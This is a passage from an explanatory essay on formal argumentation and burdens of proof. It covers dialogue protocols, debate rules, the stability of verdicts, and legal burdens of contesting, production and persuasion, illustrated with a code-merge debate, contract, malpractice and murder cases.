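A move is "in" if the other player has surrendered to it or if all the attacking replies to it are "out". Otherwise it is out. The proponent is ahead whenever the opening move is in, so the game always has a current winner. Prakken wanted this because, if a player could lose only by giving in, a stubborn player could keep going until the other got tired. The player who is behind has what Prakken calls a "burden to attack".

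In these games, a bare question counts as an attack. If side A claims that the change is safe and side B asks why, A is behind until it gives a reason. This rule is reasonable for an opening claim, but it also lets a player take the lead by asking "why?" about any premise without giving a reason to doubt it.

Prakken calls an attacking move relevant if it changes the status of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if an attack at the same point would have changed that status. His strict protocol allows only relevant moves and gives the turn to whichever player is behind. A player therefore keeps the turn only until they take the lead.

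The idea that the current result should determine whose turn it is comes from Loui. His *Process and Policy*, written in 1992 and published in 1998, deals with reasoning under limited resources. Someone with limited time cannot construct every argument, so the case for accepting a conclusion depends partly on how they searched for arguments. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken calls protocols in which the result controls the turn "immediate-response" and says that a good dialogue system should resolve conflicts fairly and effectively. Loui and Prakken both think that how strict a protocol should be depends on the setting. When time is short, it may be best to allow one move per turn and one reply to each move, but with more time, the players can go back and try alternatives.

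Under the strict protocol, side B must raise its objections one at a time. Its first objection to A1 puts B ahead, and the rules forbid a second until side A has replied, because it would change nothing. If A can make only three replies, it still loses to the fourth objection, so the protocol protects A only if the number of replies it is allowed grows with the number of objections. The record is easier to judge, though, because A leaves one objection unanswered instead of seven.

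Prakken also describes a looser protocol for settings where the parties can't reply immediately, such as a parliamentary debate. An attack needs only to give the speaker a new way to win or take one away from the opponent. In his example, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga may object in a single turn that newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause and that the car's top speed is very high. Paul must answer both objections to regain the lead. The rule doesn't limit how many objections Olga can make, so flooding becomes possible again.

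Neither protocol solves the problem of the last word, and the strict one arguably makes it worse. Under the strict protocol, the turn passes only when the speaker has taken the lead, so whoever has just finished a turn is always winning. If someone stops the debate then, the last speaker wins, however many branches the debate has. The problem doesn't arise when the debate ends because the losing player has no legal move left, but Prakken expects this to be rare and says realistic dialogues will usually end by agreement or by an outside decision.

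One could instead end the debate only when the side that is behind has failed to find a reply within an agreed time. Its silence would then be better evidence, because the judge would know that it had a turn and a motive to reply. But each successful reply would give the other side a new period to respond, so the debate might last a very long time. Any cap on the debate's total length would bring back the advantage of speaking last.

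#### Replies already contained in the record

Some missing replies need no new information. Suppose side A says in its argument from the tests that they ran on Monday, and in its argument about the lock that a programmer added it on Tuesday. Together, these premises show that nobody has tested the program with the lock in it. Side B could therefore argue against A1 using only A's own statements, but might overlook this argument.

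Prakken proves that if the players have made every relevant argument of this kind and nobody has surrendered, the current winner matches the result of grounded semantics applied to the premises the players have defended. Otherwise, side A could be ahead even though the information in the record counts against it. Other systems, including those of Loui, Gordon and Brewka, apply the logic to all the premises that nobody has challenged or retracted, whether or not a player has noticed what follows from them. A judge who works this way can supply the argument about Monday and Tuesday, but not the argument from the logs, because it depends on a fact that nobody has stated.

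A rule that allows only one reply to each argument can prevent a side from making such an argument. By the time side A mentions Tuesday, side B has already used its one reply to A1 on the point about concurrent writes. Prakken regards this as a reason to let players return to earlier moves, even though doing so makes the debate less tidy.

### Deciding in advance which replies count

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treat the limit on arguments as fixed and look for the rule that leads the judge to the fewest mistakes. In their model, five aspects of a question each favour one of two answers, X or Y, and the right answer is the one that most aspects favour. All 32 combinations are equally likely. Both debaters know which answer each aspect favours, but the judge does not, and neither debater can lie about an aspect. The debater for X cites one aspect that favours X,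 and the debater for Y may then cite one that favours Y.

If the judge accepts any reply as adequate, the debater for X wins only when all five aspects favour X, and the judge gets 15 of the 32 cases wrong. If the judge accepts no reply, the debater for X wins unless all five favour Y, and the judge again gets 15 wrong. Under the best rules, the judge gets only three wrong. The table gives one of these rules.

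| Aspect cited for X | Replies that win for Y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All the aspects have equal weight, yet aspect 2 is an adequate reply to aspect 1 and aspect 4 is not. Against aspect 3, only aspect 4 of these two is adequate. The judge is wrong in only three cases: when the aspects favouring X are just 1 and 2, just 3 and 4, or just 1, 3 and 5. If instead the debater for X gives two arguments and the debater for Y gives none, the judge is wrong in four cases even under the best possible rule.

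The rule works because it makes a missing reply informative. When the debater for X cites aspect 1, the debater for Y can win only by citing aspect 2, and would certainly do so if it favoured Y. If that debater says anything else or stays silent, the judge can be sure that aspect 2 favours X. The judge therefore learns about at least two aspects, even without a reply.

People seem to apply something like this in ordinary arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein asked people to imagine debating whether education was improving in most of the world's capitals. The opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and there is time to cite only one city where it got better. People chose Manila most often, ahead of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although every capital counts equally in the debate.

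In the merge debate, the judge could announce beforehand that the only adequate reply to an argument from tests is to point out a relevant gap in them. B1 would meet this requirement. If side B complained about the documentation instead, the judge could treat A1 as unanswered and infer that B had probably found no gap. The rule also limits flooding, since ten complaints on other subjects would not count as a reply. But real debaters can mislead, and the judge must know enough about the subject to decide in advance which replies to require. In the model, the judge knows all five aspects and only lacks knowledge of which answer each one favours.

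### Testing whether a verdict could still change

A judge who has to stop a debate can at least check whether more replies could have changed the result. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) adapts this test to Dung's frameworks, and *Stability and Relevance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2022) analyses it for grounded semantics.

The test uses an incomplete argumentation framework, which separates the arguments and attacks that are certainly present from those that might be. A completion is an ordinary framework that results from deciding whether to include each uncertain element. An argument is stable if it has the same label in every completion. For an unfinished debate, the certain part is the record so far, and the uncertain part contains the replies that someone could still make.

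Suppose the merge debate stops after A2. At that point A1 is in, and the judge knows of two possible further arguments, B2 and the logs. The debate then has four completions.

| Arguments added after A2 | Label of A1 |
|---|---|
| None | in |
| The logs only | in |
| B2 only | out |
| B2 and the logs | in |

A1 is out in one of the four completions, so it is not stable, and the judge should treat the verdict as provisional. Suppose side A had also answered B1 by arguing that the program always runs as a single process, and that no possible reply attacks this argument. B1 would then be out in every completion and A1 would be in, whatever happened to the argument about the lock. The verdict would be stable, so the judge could stop without hearing B2.

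Under Prakken's strict protocol, side A could not have made that extra argument. After A2, side A was already ahead, so a second answer to B1 would not have changed the status of the opening move. The looser protocol would have allowed the second answer because it gives A another way to win. A rule designed to save time can therefore exclude the backup arguments that make it safe to end a debate early.

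The test can require a lot of computation. Ten possible arguments give up to 1,024 completions, and thirty can give more than a billion. An argument is stable only if no completion gives it a different label. Checking this is coNP-complete under grounded semantics, so no known method is fast in all cases. Many debates are easier. If every possible reply attacks just one argument and the graph is a tree, the judge can start from the ends of the branches and work out which labels each argument could still receive. The difficult cases are those in which one possible reply attacks several arguments. Odekerken and her co-authors have also developed fast approximations for a system that the Dutch police use to ask people about suspected online fraud. The system can stop asking questions once the answers could no longer change its conclusion.

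For most debates, making the list is the harder problem. The judge must write down every reply that could still be made and which arguments it would attack. If the list is empty, every verdict is stable, including one that depends on an obvious oversight. If the list allows for an unspecified, unanswerable objection to each argument, no argument that is in can be stable. The police can list the questions they might still ask, but a judge who could list every possible reply in a technical debate would already know enough to decide it with little help from the debaters. The debaters could supply the list themselves, although the side that is behind would have an incentive to pad it.

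The test also gives a far-fetched reply the same weight as a likely one. *Formalizing Scenario Analysis* (2013) uses probabilities instead. In its model, participants debate from an agreed set of facts, and an observer takes a "snapshot" of which claims stand at a given time. The snapshot is reliable if the participants have had time to present every argument based on the initial information, and if there is a limit on the probability that new information will appear later. More time for debate would probably bring out the argument about Monday and Tuesday. The logs would be new information, and to estimate the probability of such information appearing, the judge would need to know how thoroughly side A had already searched.

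## Duties to contest, to claim and to produce evidence

Courts have procedural rules that determine in advance who must speak on an issue and what follows if that party stays silent, so they seldom ask how likely a missing reply was. Prakken and Sartor describe five burdens of this kind, besides the burden of persuasion, and explain how to add each to a model of argument.

| Burden | Who bears it | When it applies | Result of failure |
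|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting | The party that a claim would harm | Once the other side has made the claim | The claim counts as conceded |
| Claiming | The party that a statement would help | At the first stage where that party could make it | The judge disregards the statement |
| Production | The party that the law names for the issue | Before anyone weighs the evidence | The judge decides the issue against that party |
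| Argument | The party relying on a statement, factual or not | Before the judge uses the statement | The judge may not use the statement |
| Tactical | Whoever would probably lose if the dispute stopped now | At any point | A risk of losing, but no automatic result |

### Contesting and claiming

In Dutch and Italian civil cases, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party has not contested, even if the claimant offered no evidence for it. To model this, Prakken and Sartor sort premises into three kinds. An ordinary premise can be attacked, and the judge then compares the two arguments. An assumption holds only until there is evidence against it. A "certain" premise, which is what an uncontested claim becomes, cannot be attacked.

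If this rule applied to the merge debate, B's statement that the program releases the lock too early would become a certain premise because side A did not answer it. If A produced the logs a week later, they would come too late to change the result, whereas under grounded semantics they could still reverse it if the judge reopened the debate.

However, the concession covers only the statement, not everything that B infers from it. Side A could still argue that the early release is harmless because it happens only while the program is shutting down, when no process is writing. A would then be accepting B's premise but disputing the step from it to the conclusion that the lock fails. A graph that shows B2 as a single point cannot represent the difference between accepting the premise and accepting the inference.

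Contesting a claim is also much easier than refuting it. Side A could have avoided conceding B2 by simply denying it, without producing the logs. With room to answer only three of ten objections, it could still deny all ten in one sentence. But if judges accepted blanket denials, every debater would open with one and the rule would have no effect, so the judge would have to say how specific a denial must be.

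Gordon and Walton (2010), in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens*, call this duty the burden of questioning. Their informal description covers allegations made at any point in the argument, but their formal definition covers only propositions raised in the opening stage. Each of these has the status "claimed" or "questioned", and any that nobody has questioned by the end of that stage counts as conceded. The parties use this rule to set aside what they agree on before the argument starts. B2 comes up in the middle of the argument, so under the formal definition side A's silence about it would concede nothing.

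Dutch civil procedure also imposes a burden of claiming. The plaintiff must claim all the operative facts, meaning those that normally suffice for the legal claim, at the first possible stage. The defendant must do the same for any exception. At the end, the judge disregards every argument for a conclusion that a party should have claimed but did not.

Side B meets this duty for B2, which it stated in its first turn after side A mentioned the lock. The duty would matter more for arguments that nobody made. Suppose both sides had given the judge a folder containing the logs, and the judge saw in them that every write finishes in time. If side A had a duty to claim this but had not done so, the judge would have to ignore it. Similarly, a judge who worked out from the dates that nobody had tested the program with the lock in it would have to ignore that unless side B had made the point. The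 rule stops the judge from arguing one side's case, but it also leads to some verdicts that the judge has reason to think wrong.

### Producing evidence and giving reasons

The burden of production requires a party to offer some evidence before an issue goes to whoever decides the facts. The standard is low. On one common formulation, the evidence is enough if reasonable people could disagree about the issue after hearing it. If a party does not meet this standard, the judge decides the issue against that party as a matter of law, without sending it to a jury.

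The law often assigns this burden by dividing a rule into conditions and exceptions. A contract normally exists if one person made an offer and another accepted it, but not if the person who accepted was insane at the time. If that person is sued in a civil case, the plaintiff must produce evidence of the offer and the acceptance, and the defendant must produce evidence that she was insane. If she produces none, the judge must rule that she was sane, even if she was not.

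Prakken and Sartor model a failure to meet this burden as an extra argument from the judge. It defeats the party's argument, and the procedure allows no reply to it. Suppose side B has the burden of production for B2 but only asserts it. The judge's argument then defeats B2 and A1 is in, although side A has not replied to B2. If B points to the line of code where the lock opens, B2 survives this check and the judge has to weigh it.

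Whether an unsupported assertion stands therefore depends on which duty comes first. Under the Dutch and Italian rule, side B needs no evidence for a factual claim until side A disputes it, so an unsupported B2 would stand. A judge who required evidence first would reject it. Starting with the duty to contest saves effort when the other side has had a fair chance to object, because the parties only have to prove disputed claims. When the other side had no turn left, requiring evidence first seems much safer.

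The burden of argument extends the same idea to statements that are not about facts. In Dutch civil procedure, it applies to the plaintiff's main claims and the defendant's main counterclaims. In the model, a statement subject to this burden cannot serve as a starting premise, so the party must derive it from something else. B2's claim that the lock opens "too early" is an example. The time at which the lock opens is a fact, but whether that is too early is a judgment, so B would have to give a reason for it, such as that another process can start writing before the first has finished.

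### A murder trial in four stages

The tactical burden is a duty only in a loose sense, since no law or judge imposes it. Prakken and Sartor illustrate it with a murder case. Intentional killing is murder unless it was done in self-defence. The prosecution must produce evidence of the killing and the intent. The defence must produce evidence of self-defence, because the prosecution cannot be expected to anticipate every excuse the accused might offer. If the defence does so, the prosecution must persuade the court that there was no self-defence.

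| Stage | New evidence | Likely result if the trial stopped here | Tactical burden | Defence's burden of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prosecution proves the killing and the intent. | Conviction | Defence | Not yet met |
| 2 | A witness says the victim threatened the accused with a knife. | Possible acquittal | Prosecution | Met |
| 3 | A second witness says the accused had time to run away. | Conviction | Defence | No longer relevant |
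| 4 | The defence shows that the second witness is a friend of the victim. | Acquittal | Prosecution | No longer relevant |

The table assumes the judge finds the testimony about the knife good enough at stage 2. If the judge thought no reasonable person could infer self-defence from it, self-defence would no longer be an issue in the case and the prosecution would not need the second witness. Once the defence has met its burden of production, that burden no longer matters, even if the second witness later makes self-defence look implausible.

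The tactical burden shifts at every stage, just as the label of A1 changed with every reply. But the parties can only estimate who bears it. At stage 3, for example, the defence has to guess that the court will believe the second witness over the first. Gordon and Walton point out that the judge and jury take no part in these estimates and do not reveal their view of the evidence during a trial. A party may therefore stay silent because it wrongly thinks it is ahead.

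The tactical burden is also heavier for the prosecution than for the defence. To regain the lead at stage 3, the prosecution must remove the doubt about self-defence. At stage 4, the defence only has to raise that doubt again, which it does by discrediting the second witness, without new evidence about the knife.

### Why people say that the burden shifts

Prakken and Sartor, following the legal scholar C. R. Williams, distinguish two burdens in the first two stages. The defence had a burden of production, which it met. The prosecution then acquired a tactical burden, because it now risked losing if it did nothing. They think that saying the burden of proof shifted to the prosecution confuses the two, since the prosecution never acquired the burden of production.

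Silence has different consequences under the two burdens. If the prosecution had a burden of production at stage 2, it would automatically lose the issue if it did not respond. With only a tactical burden, it can stay silent and leave the court to assess the first witness, which might be sensible if the witness had contradicted himself several times.

The same thing happens in civil cases. Suppose a plaintiff calls two witnesses who say that the defendant accepted his offer, and relies on the generalisation that two witnesses who agree are usually telling the truth. The defendant would be wise to challenge their credibility, but no rule requires her to. She doesn't have to prove that she refused the offer, only to leave enough doubt about whether she accepted it.

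In the merge debate, B2 places a tactical burden on side A. A judge who compares the arguments may still find B2 weaker than A2, and side A might have stayed silent because it expected this. Applying grounded semantics directly to the debate record rules out that judgment, which in effect turns the tactical burden into a burden of production.

Gordon and Walton hold, unlike Prakken and Sartor, that a party can meet its burden of production and later fail it. In their model, a party meets the burden if it has at least one applicable argument, which is roughly one whose premises hold and to which no exception applies. They consider the objection that even a worthless argument would then be enough, and reply that the other side can attack or question it. If an attack succeeds, the party no longer meets the burden.

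This could make the burden of production harder to meet than it looks. The same low standard applies to the exceptions, so even a weak argument that the first witness lied would remove his testimony unless the defence could answer it. A much stronger argument that there was no self-defence would not have this effect, because the standard requires only that some applicable argument exist, not that it outweigh those on the other side. If the purpose of the burden is to keep hopeless issues from the jury, the one-time check that Prakken and Sartor describe seems the better rule.

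### When the parties disagree about who must go first

Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005) show in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* that the parties can also dispute whether a burden has shifted, and that such disputes are often implicitly about the exact form of a rule. For example, one rule for merging code might be that a change is safe if it passes all tests, unless its locks are faulty. Another might be that a change is safe if it passes all tests and its locks are sound. Many programmers would use these rules interchangeably, but the first makes faulty locks an exception, so side B must produce evidence of a fault. Under the second, side A must produce evidence that the locks work. If nobody produces evidence about the locks, the change is safe under the first rule but not shown to be safe under the second.

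In a court, the judge settles such disputes. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, adds a judge to his earlier two-player games. The judge mostly moderates while the parties argue, and afterwards decides the case alone. By default, the burden of production lies with whoever made a statement, so a bare "why?" still puts that party behind. The judge can instead place the burden on the party who asked. A party can also make the judge decide who has the burden by answering "why p?" with "why not p?". Neither party can challenge the ruling, although Prakken suggests a version in which they could argue about the burden before the judge decides.

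His main example is a dispute over 500 euros. The plaintiff relies on a signed contract, the defendant denies that the signature is hers, and the plaintiff asks her why. The judge rules that the plaintiff must prove the signature is hers because he is the one relying on it, and the plaintiff proves it by comparing it with three others. The defendant then says that she was insane when she agreed, and produces a court document declaring her insane. The plaintiff disputes the document, but this time the judge puts the burden of proof on the party disputing the evidence. Because the document looks official, the plaintiff must prove that it is not genuine. He has a laboratory report as evidence that it is forged, but the report arrived too late and the judge excludes it.

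Finally, the plaintiff argues that he could not have known about the insanity because the defendant looked normal throughout the negotiations. The defendant doesn't reply, and the judge closes the argument. The judge rejects the plaintiff's last argument, even though the defendant left it unanswered, because he could have checked the court's register, and the defendant wins.

Prakken's judge may even reject a premise that no party disputed, whereas the civil rule that Prakken and Sartor describe would put such a premise beyond attack. An explicit concession has more force in Prakken's model. If the defendant had openly conceded the main claim, and the judge had accepted that as a valid move, the judge would have had to end the dispute. In the merge debate, a judge with these powers could reject B2 even though side A failed to answer it, but this would be useful only if the judge could read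 the code.

The drawback of firm procedural rules is that they can make a judge disregard relevant evidence. When the laboratory report is excluded, the judge treats the document as genuine despite evidence that it was forged. A debate judge who refused to look at the logs because side A submitted them after its last turn would do much the same. Without a deadline, though, side B could never be sure that it had seen all the evidence it had to answer.

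### Dropped arguments in competitive debating

Competitive debate has its own version of the burden of contesting. In American policy debate, where two teams argue for and against a proposed policy, judges write each argument next to its reply. They usually treat an argument with no reply (a "dropped" argument) as conceded. Other formats are less strict. Judges in British parliamentary debating generally ask how convincing a reasonable, well-informed listener would find an argument, so a weak argument remains weak even if nobody answers it.

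Even judges who follow the convention closely tend to recognise limits to it. A claim without a reason does not count as an argument, so the other team need not answer it. This resembles the burden of argument and is the opposite of the Dutch and Italian rule that an uncontested fact needs no support. Many judges also reject obviously false claims, such as one that gets a well-known date wrong, much as Prakken's judge may reject an undisputed premise. Debaters may not introduce new lines of argument in the last speech, when the other team can no longer reply.

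A conceded argument doesn't necessarily decide the debate either, so a careful judge asks what it would prove if it were true. If side B says that the change makes the program start more slowly and side A ignores this, the judge may accept the point and still find that a slower start doesn't affect safety.

The main argument for the convention is that it keeps the judge's own opinions out of the result. If judges could weigh every unanswered argument as they liked, a team might lose to an objection that its opponents never raised and it had no chance to answer. The convention also gives debaters a strong reason to engage with each other, and it narrows the debate as it goes on, since each team can build on whatever the other has left unanswered.

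Critics of the convention complain that it encourages debaters to flood their opponents with arguments, since a bad argument can take much longer to answer than to state. This is partly why policy debaters are notorious for speaking extremely fast. Judges can reduce the incentive by insisting on reasons, but they must then decide what counts as a reason, which restores some of the discretion the convention was meant to exclude. The exception for patently false claims also restores some discretion, and it is least useful on technical questions, where the judge is least likely to recognise a false claim.

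How much these objections matter depends on the purpose of the debate. *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) contrasts courts, which have to make practical decisions, with critical discussions, where people often just want to know whether to believe something more or less. A tournament needs a winner, and a predictable rule about dropped arguments helps to produce one. A team deciding whether to merge the code also has to reach a decision, but that decision should depend on whether the lock works. For that team, the rule is harder to justify unless it leads debaters to expose more mistakes than it hides.

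How the convention applies to B2 depends on why side A did not answer it. If A had another turn and used it to discuss the documentation, a policy judge would probably treat B2 as conceded, provided B had given a reason for it. If the limit was four turns, B2 came in the last speech, when debaters may normally still answer their opponents' latest arguments. B2 answers A2, so the ban on new arguments would probably not exclude it.

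A stricter judge might exclude B2 anyway because side A could not reply. But side A would then win only because it had the last argument, just as side B would have before. It would be fairer to let B2 into the debate without treating it as conceded. Side B would then have to support it with evidence, as if side A had denied it, and the judge would have to weigh it against the argument about the lock.

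## Who loses when the arguments balance

A judge who weighs B2 against the argument about the lock may find them equally convincing. The side with the burden of persuasion on that issue then loses it. This burden matters only at the end of a dispute, when all the evidence is in, and only if the judge is still in doubt.

The same party can gain from doubt on one issue and lose from it on another. In the contract case, the plaintiff has to persuade the court that the defendant accepted his offer, so the defendant wins if the evidence about the acceptance balances. But if she claims that she was insane at the time, Prakken and Sartor explain that she wins on this point only if the court finds her insanity more probable than not. If the evidence about her sanity balances, she loses, even though she met her burden of production by offering some evidence. A model of the burden of persuasion has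 to give both results.

### The proponent's handicap

The argument game for grounded semantics already contains a burden of persuasion. As in the procedure for striking out attacks, the opponent's reply only has to match its target, but the proponent's must defeat its target without being defeated in return (strict defeat). In *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, Prakken and Sartor describe the proponent's task as justifying an argument and the opponent's as merely interfering with it.

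This asymmetry gives the right result for the acceptance. Suppose the plaintiff's witness says the defendant accepted, and an equally credible witness says she refused. As the proponent, the plaintiff needs an argument that strictly defeats the second witness's testimony. His own witness's testimony only ties with it, and he may not repeat that argument, so he loses.

The game gives the wrong result on the question of the defendant's insanity. Suppose she produces a written medical statement as evidence of it, the plaintiff offers evidence that the statement may not be authentic, and the court cannot decide whether it is. By law, the plaintiff should win. In the game, however, he is still the proponent, so raising a doubt about the statement is not enough. He has to strictly defeat it, which he cannot do, so the defendant wins. Making the defendant the proponent for the whole game would correct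 this, but she would then also have to prove that she never accepted the offer. In 2007, Prakken and Sartor considered this a problem for almost all the logics of this kind then available.

### Letting the roles switch

Prakken had proposed a solution in 2001, a game that assigns the roles statement by statement. Its input includes a list, for each party, of the statements that party must prove. The plaintiff starts as proponent. Whenever the opponent argues for a statement on their own list, the roles reverse, and that player, now the proponent, must strictly defeat any counterargument. The table shows the dispute about insanity, with offer and acceptance on the plaintiff's list and insanity on the defendant's.

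| Player | Argument | Role | What the argument must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | An offer and an acceptance created a contract. | Proponent | Open the game |
| Defendant | A medical statement shows that she was insane. | Proponent, because insanity is on her list | Strictly defeat the argument for the contract |
| Plaintiff | The medical statement may not be authentic. | Opponent | At least match the medical statement |
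| Defendant | None available | Proponent | Strictly defeat the doubt about the statement |

The defendant cannot meet the last requirement because the evidence balances, so the plaintiff wins. If the parties had disagreed about the acceptance instead, the defendant would have remained the opponent and would only have needed to raise a doubt.

The drawback is that nobody found a Dung-style semantics for this game, a rule for computing the same winners from a graph of arguments and the defeats between them. One can test an argument by searching through the possible games, but general results about grounded semantics, such as the proof that every graph has exactly one grounded extension, do not automatically apply to the game.

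The 2001 game also treats the two lists as fixed, although parties often disagree about who has the burden. Prakken and Sartor's 2007 version lets a player argue that the other has the burden. The other player can attack this argument like any other, and can also dispute who has the burden of proving it. The plaintiff has the burden on the main claim by default. When both sides keep putting forward evenly matched arguments, the rules let the defendant, but not the plaintiff, repeat an argument, so the plaintiff loses unless he shows that the defendant has the burden.

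They apply the game to an Italian case about a man, "Mr. L.", who possessed archaeological items. Under a 1909 law, such items belonged to the state unless someone had found them before the law came into force. Mr. L. said his had been in private hands since before then. At the end of his trial for theft, "absolute uncertainty remained" about when they had been found. The criminal court put the burden of persuasion on the prosecution and acquitted him. The state then sued him for the items in a civil court, which required him to prove the date, and he lost them.

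*Burden of Persuasion*, by Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, also makes burdens part of the argument itself, treating them as meta-arguments (arguments about other arguments).

### Default and inverted burdens

In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (2011), Prakken and Sartor represented distributed burdens without giving up Dung's semantics. They built the burden into the rule that decides which attacks count as defeats, which produces an ordinary graph that grounded semantics or any of Dung's other semantics can label.

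Their model depends on distinguishing two kinds of burden by what follows when a party fails to meet them. If a party fails to meet a default burden on a statement, the statement is unproven, and the judge may remain agnostic about it. If a party fails to meet an inverted burden, the judge must accept the opposite of the statement.

By default, the side making the main claim has the burden of proving it and, normally, everything that supports it. The burden is inverted when the law explicitly requires the other side to prove part of its counterargument, as with the insanity defence. If the defendant fails to prove that she was insane, the court must assume she was sane. According to Prakken and Sartor, this kind of inversion occurs in civil cases but never in criminal ones.

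Their civil example is medical malpractice. A patient can claim compensation if a doctor's negligence injured him, but under Italian law the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent. If the evidence balances, the court must accept that she was negligent. If the patient had to prove negligence instead, balanced evidence would leave negligence, its absence and the claim for compensation all defensible, and he would lose.

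To produce these results, Prakken and Sartor give each argument X a weight w(X) and set a margin β by which a winning argument must outweigh its rival. If X and Y support opposite conclusions, whether X defeats Y depends on the burden of proof on X's conclusion.

| Burden on X's conclusion | X defeats Y if |
|---|---|
| Inverted | w(X) > w(Y) + β |
| Default | w(X) ≥ w(Y) |
| None | w(X) + β ≥ w(Y) |

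The examples give the intended results only if each of the three conditions in the original definition applies to one kind of burden. The definition joins the conditions with "or else", which could also mean that an argument that fails the first condition may still succeed under the third. Under that reading, with β = 0, an argument with an inverted burden could defeat an equally strong rival, and the inversion would make no difference to a tie.

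Under a default burden, X only has to match Y to defeat it, but X wins only if Y does not also defeat X. If Y has no burden, w(X) must therefore exceed w(Y) by more than β for X to win. With a tie or a smaller lead, the two arguments defeat each other and both remain undecided.

Most civil cases use the preponderance of the evidence as their standard of proof. This standard requires an argument to be only slightly stronger than its rival, so β is 0. The malpractice case then has these results.

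| Weight for negligence | Weight against | If the doctor has an inverted burden | If the patient has a default burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Not negligent, patient loses | Not negligent, patient loses |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Negligent, patient wins | Negligent, patient wins |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Negligent, patient wins | Undecided, patient loses |

The burden affects only the last row. Under an inverted burden, the doctor's argument fails there because 0.5 is not greater than 0.5. The patient's argument has no burden, so it succeeds by being at least as strong. Under a default burden on the patient, each argument defeats the other.

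With a larger margin, the burden would affect more than exact ties. If β were 0.3, the doctor would lose even in the first row, because her argument weighs 0.6 and would have to weigh more than 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The patient's weaker argument would defeat hers. Combining a high standard of proof with an inverted burden is therefore very harsh, because the court would have to accept that she was negligent although the evidence favoured her.

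Prakken and Sartor's criminal example uses a margin of 0.8 to represent proof beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution has a default burden to show that the accused did not act in self-defence, and the accused has no burden of persuasion. Since the weights of the two opposing arguments add up to 1, the prosecution's argument has to weigh more than 0.9 to exceed that margin.

| Weight for self-defence | Weight against | Which arguments succeed | Status of self-defence | Verdict |
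|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Only the prosecution's | Overruled | Conviction |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Both | Defensible | Acquittal |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Only the defence's | Justified | Acquittal |

In the middle row, the prosecution's argument is clearly stronger, but 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 is more than 0.7, so the defence's argument defeats it in return. Prakken and Sartor write that self-defence, its absence and the case for punishment are all "justified" here. This must be a slip, because two arguments that defeat each other are defensible under their definitions, and they gave that result for such a case earlier in the paper.

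In this row, if the prosecution's burden were inverted, the court would have to accept that the accused acted in self-defence, although most of the evidence was against it. With a default burden, the court acquits without deciding whether that is true.

The weights are only shorthand for comparative judgments, such as judging one argument much stronger than another. A judge could apply the model without calculating anything.

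In this model, weights and burdens also affect only rebutting attacks. Undercutting attacks, such as B1's attack on A1 in the merge debate, always succeed. Changing the burden of persuasion would not stop B1 from defeating A1, however strong the tests were in other respects, so side A would still need an argument against B1.

### Labelling first and applying burdens afterwards

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, first compute the ordinary grounded labelling of the graph, then apply the burdens to the labels without changing the graph. Arguments labelled in or out keep their labels, and the burdens may settle those labelled undecided.

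An undecided argument for a burdened statement is out if an argument for the opposite is at least as strong and not itself out, or if any step it directly relies on is still in doubt. An undecided argument for the opposite of a burdened statement gets the benefit of the doubt, so it is in unless a stronger rival is in or a step it directly relies on is out. An undecided argument that no burden favours or disfavours can become in only if all rivals of equal or greater strength are out and all the steps it directly relies on are in.

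This version of the malpractice case adds a step to the argument. The doctor was diligent if she followed the medical guidelines, but the court cannot tell whether she did. The patient has the burden of persuasion on the doctor's liability, and the doctor has the burden on her own diligence.

| Argument | First pass | Second pass | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient suffered harm. | in | in | in |
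| The doctor followed the guidelines. | undecided | undecided | out |
| The doctor did not follow the guidelines. | undecided | undecided | in |
| She followed them, so she was not negligent. | undecided | out | out |
| She did not follow them, so she was negligent. | undecided | in | in |
| She was not negligent, so she is not liable. | undecided | out | out |
| The patient suffered harm, so she is liable. | undecided | in | in |

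The first pass leaves almost everything open because the dispute about the guidelines affects every later step. In the second pass, the doctor's argument that she was diligent fails because it depends on a doubtful step. The argument that she was negligent also depends on a doubtful step, but it gets the benefit of the doubt. The doctor's only argument against liability relied on her diligence, so it fails too. The patient therefore meets his burden on liability without proving that she was negligent.

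The court therefore accepts that the doctor was negligent but remains unsure whether she broke the guidelines, even though breaking them was the only reason anyone gave for thinking her negligent. Calegari and Sartor defend this result. The court accepts negligence because she failed to provide a convincing argument against it, and that failure does not establish what she did.

For those who find this inconsistent, a further step called completion restores the ordinary rule that an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out. The claim that she followed the guidelines then has to be out, because it attacks the argument that she was negligent, and the claim that she did not follow them has to be in. The second pass without completion seems to describe the evidence better. It would be unfair for a later disciplinary hearing at the hospital to treat the breach as established when nobody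 had proved it.

Completion is also not always possible. Calegari and Sartor give the example of a chain of reasoning that starts from a premise carrying a burden of persuasion and ends by contradicting that premise. The second pass rejects the premise. The ordinary rule would allow this rejection only if the conclusion were in, but the conclusion relies on the rejected premise and so attacks itself.

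### Burdens at several levels

Calegari and Sartor's arguments have an internal structure of rules and conclusions. *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation* (Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor, 2021) presents a method meant to work on any of Dung's graphs, where an argument is just a point. The judge can place a burden on any set of arguments and make some burdens heavier than others. *A comprehensive account of the burden of persuasion in abstract argumentation* (Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor, 2023) describes the method at greater length.

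The judge first works out which sets of arguments the chosen semantics would accept if only the unburdened arguments existed. The judge then compares the possible outcomes for the whole graph and discards an outcome if another preserves all the same parts of this result and more. Next, the judge adds the arguments with the lightest burden and repeats the comparison, and so on up to the heaviest.

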